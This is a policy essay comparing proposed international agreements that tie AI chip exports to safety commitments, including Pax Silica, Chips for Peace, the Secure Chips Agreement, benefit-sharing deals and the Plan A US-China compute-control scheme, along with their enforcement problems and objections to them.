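The closest thing to a supplier club in 2026 is Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with eleven signatories, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026). By June 2026 it had 24 members, including Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, as reported in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The EU joined that month, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

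In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members promise to cooperate on investment security and on enforcing their own technology controls, and to try to give trusted partners access to the whole range of AI technology. They have not agreed to demand any restriction from the states they supply, and the text contains no common export conditions and no penalty for undercutting one another.

In June, 35 countries signed a second Pax Silica declaration, which favours pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads the initiative, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", The National reports.

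Washington has been stricter about loyalty. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc 2026) reports that in August it drafted a letter telling the signatories of both declarations that they could not also join China's rival AI framework. If access to chips depended on staying out of that framework, Chinese help would become only an outside option for these states.

On 15 November 2026 ten states signed the San Francisco Declaration, a further Pax Silica agreement on protecting sensitive technology. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed to set up five working groups but took on no treaty-like legal obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*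 (2026). Taiwan and the Netherlands, which could each block chip production, did not sign. Four days after Singapore signed, the new American rule required buyers there to get licences for advanced chips, so joining evidently doesn't protect a recipient from new conditions.

China has probably exported few advanced AI chips so far, since Huawei cannot meet demand at home. If Huawei exported a quarter of its output, that would be less than 1% of Nvidia's output. But a small state doesn't need many chips. The world added about 12 million H100-equivalents in the last year of the *AI Index*'s count, mostly from Nvidia, so even 1% of Nvidia's output could be roughly 100,000 a year. The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed Switzerland about 50,000 over three years. So China could undercut American conditions for a few small states long before it could do so for a large one.

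American officials are trying to persuade countries to adopt American AI technology before they adopt China's. The Institute for Progress' *America's AI Exports Program* describes this opportunity as temporary, but warns that the government lacks the staff and money to make deals in every market. A government rushing to make deals is also less likely to insist on safety conditions.

### Chips for Peace

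Cullen O'Keefe would use the suppliers' position to spread safety rules. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes a club led by the United States and its democratic allies, which together contribute over 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Most states could join if they accepted three commitments:

- They would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent global catastrophes.
- States that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members.
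- Members would keep dangerous AI from outsiders, through export controls on chips and possibly on cloud computing and model weights.

The safety rules would be narrow. Developers would test models for dangerous capabilities before release, and the agreement would cover only models that have them. As compensation for the cost of regulation, poorer members could choose among benefits such as subsidised models, computing capacity to run them, training and cash.

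An international body would write common standards, and each government would put them into its own law. To find violations, the body would send inspectors, members would review one another, and governments would use their intelligence services. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier chips and software.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield, links chip sales more directly to inspection. A new International AI Agency would set safety standards and check whether states followed them. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would then refuse to sell large quantities of the best chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. The model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's rule that members may export nuclear material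 only under international safeguards.

Belfield would build the system in four phases. Suppliers would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record every transfer. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) could be enough to start this registry. In the second phase, the last recorded holder would be responsible for a missing chip, and auditors would check the records at random. The third would add security features to the chips, such as location checks. Suppliers would withhold chips from states outside the system only in the fourth phase, and a state could regain access by complying.

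Belfield also explains that suppliers might not undercut one another because a state that has regulated its own AI companies would not want to equip a "compute haven", where developers could escape those rules much as companies escape taxes. In the game above, this makes the restriction more valuable to each supplier. The argument is a good one for allies with similar regulations, but the June declaration suggests that many of them are moving away from such rules.

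### Benefits in return for restraint

A supplier could also offer the benefits of AI instead of chips. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the United States trade money, medical technology, military protection or access to advanced models for commitments on dangerous AI. It distinguishes *benefit-sharing*, which leaves the balance of power largely unchanged, from *power-sharing*, which makes the recipient significantly stronger.

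Washington could adjust how much power it gave away by offering models one to three generations old, models built for a single purpose such as healthcare, or monitored access that it could end at any time. These benefits might persuade a state with no frontier developers to accept safety rules. China would probably want more before it stopped frontier development, such as a say in how America used its most powerful models. Otherwise, Washington could stop sharing after China had given up its programme.

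The two sides could take small, reversible steps, with inspectors checking each one. China might halt its programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if America broke the deal. Each side could also put valuable assets in escrow, which it would forfeit if it broke the agreement.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, a proposed joint American and Chinese system, through a scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor, describes three steps: the two states take joint control of new chip supplies, find existing chips, and move nearly all of them to data centres that each side can audit.

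Companies would keep training models, but only below a capability ceiling that both states raised together. They would pause for several years once AI matched the best human experts, and use it to make more powerful systems safe. Other countries would get data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth, but little say in the rules.

Under the plan, auditors and monitoring equipment would reveal a breach. If one side broke the deal, the other could destroy the violator's compute but would lose its own. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman notes that the plan would put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia to keep them vulnerable, and doubts that this vulnerability would make the arrangement stable.

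### How the proposals hold up

| | Chips for Peace | Secure Chips Agreement | Benefit-sharing | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a surplus? | Probably, for states with few frontier developers | Probably, if they need the chips | For modest restrictions | If both fear a race enough |
| What binds the supplier? | Checks still to be designed | An outside judge of compliance | Treaties, escrow, small steps | Audits and exposed data centres |
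| What binds the recipient after delivery? | Future chips, cloud access | Future chips, perhaps hardware | Access that can end | Audits and exposed data centres |
| Is there time to respond? | Doubtful for chips it owns | Doubtful for chips it owns | Yes, for monitored models | Yes, if few chips stay hidden |
| Is there less reason to build chips? | Somewhat | Somewhat, for small states | Little effect on China | Yes, while the deal lasts |

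A small state may gain from either chip agreement because it gives up little. How much the United States gains depends on how much it values other states' safety rules, and its recent deals suggest it values them little. The United States would find Plan A harder to accept because it would have to give up its lead. *Introducing Plan A* argues that China would welcome an enforced tie because it is losing the race. The United States would accept a tie only if it feared a race enough to prefer a tie to a probable win.

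None of the proposals fully solves the hold-up problem. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, a compliant state may import chips, but nobody has to sell them. The agency's verdict would still be useful, because if states put down deposits that they lose for breaking promises, someone has to decide whether a promise was broken. O'Keefe wants procedures that restrain the more powerful members but leaves open how those procedures would be designed. Access to models is even easier to withdraw than chips. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made the American developer Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its latest models, according to The National.

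*Sharing the AI Windfall* warns that these promises could fail when they matter most. A state with sufficiently advanced AI might no longer need trade, allies or a good reputation, so it would lose little by breaking its word. A recipient that expects this may refuse a deal today.

Recipients can break their promises too. O'Keefe worries that a state could leave the club and keep the chips and model weights it had received. Belfield points out that such a state would soon need newer chips, but by then it could already have used the old ones for a dangerous training run.

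In theory, Plan A offers more time. It estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a state using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Gan gives much shorter windows but assumes that a cheater can use all its compute, which auditors in Plan A's data centres should prevent.

Smuggling makes the 98.5% figure hard to reach in China. If about a third of the country's compute is smuggled, as Epoch AI estimates, inspectors would have to find about 95% of the smuggled chips even if they found every other chip. Plan A relies partly on sales records, which would often trace chips only as far as the smuggler.

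A small state would have less reason to build its own chips if it trusted an agreement, but neither allied club would do much to stop China from building them. Plan A isn't meant to stop China either, but it would put China's new chips under joint audit, which would make a larger domestic industry less useful for a breakout.

### Objections and replies

Belfield answers the objection that a chip club would divide states unfairly by saying that excluded states could join by complying with its rules. O'Keefe would let the states receiving benefits help write the terms from the start, and acknowledges that many poorer countries think nuclear benefit-sharing fell short of its promises. O'Keefe's proposal is probably the better answer, because letting states join under rules written by others concedes little to them.

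States also worry about sovereignty. O'Keefe proposes leaving regulation to national governments, because states would not trust an international body to regulate their AI companies directly. But even a partnership with few obligations can provoke resistance. Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* that tens of thousands of Filipinos protested against a proposed Pax Silica technology hub the size of about 3,000 football fields. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticises American policies that assume governments will readily give up sovereignty for technology.

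Plan A depends most on other states' cooperation but offers them the least influence. *Introducing Plan A* calls the states that host the chip factories "client states kept on very short leashes". Friedman objects that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have leverage and would demand security guarantees, exemptions and money. The blocking example supports this objection, since each of these states could delay joint control until it got a share.

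Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, says that Plan A has detailed rules for watching compute but almost no procedure for making decisions. For example, if China wanted to raise the capability ceiling and America didn't, they would need a way to settle it besides threatening to leave. In a reply focused on abuse of power, a supporter of the plan argues that governments could turn any of the rival plans to authoritarian ends too, and that Plan A would at least give frontier AI to more companies in more countries.

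An allied club might also antagonise China. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, already calls the signatories an exclusive circle that is blockading the AI supply chain. Belfield replies that existing controls cut China off from advanced chips completely, while the Secure Chips Agreement would offer a way to regain access. This argument has weakened since Washington began considering H200 sales. China can now apply for fairly good chips without accepting any safety inspection, so the agreement would have to offer better ones. O'Keefe expects that the club might eventually have to admit China if China builds its own chip supply chain.

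American companies worry about lost sales. Turkel reports in *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls* that critics of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the main semiconductor industry association, called it unenforceable and said it kept American firms out of important markets. Belfield would limit the controls to state-of-the-art AI chips, which make up less than 1% of high-end chips by number but a much larger share of revenue, because they are among the most expensive. Under either club, companies could keep selling to compliant states and would lose only the customers that refused. But if another supplier sells to those customers without conditions, the club's members lose the sales and the customers still avoid the restrictions.
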